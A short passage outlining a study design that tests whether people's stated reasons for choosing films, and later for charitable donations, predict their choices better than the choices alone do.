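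Once they have the data, the researchers could replace 10% of the explanations with ones from people who chose the opposite films, then 20%, and so on until the forecasts are no better than those made from choices alone. They could also test predictions that follow from a stated motive. For example, someone who says she picks short films because she has to be up early should choose longer ones on a Friday, which a model that only gives a weight to film length wouldn't predict.

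A good result for films would not carry over to motives that affect how people see themselves. The same design would work for choices about donating money to charity. In the first session, the larger donation would always go to the better-run charity. The second session would separate the donation's size from how well the charity is run, to show whether people who said they gave for efficiency still chose the better-run charity when it received less.
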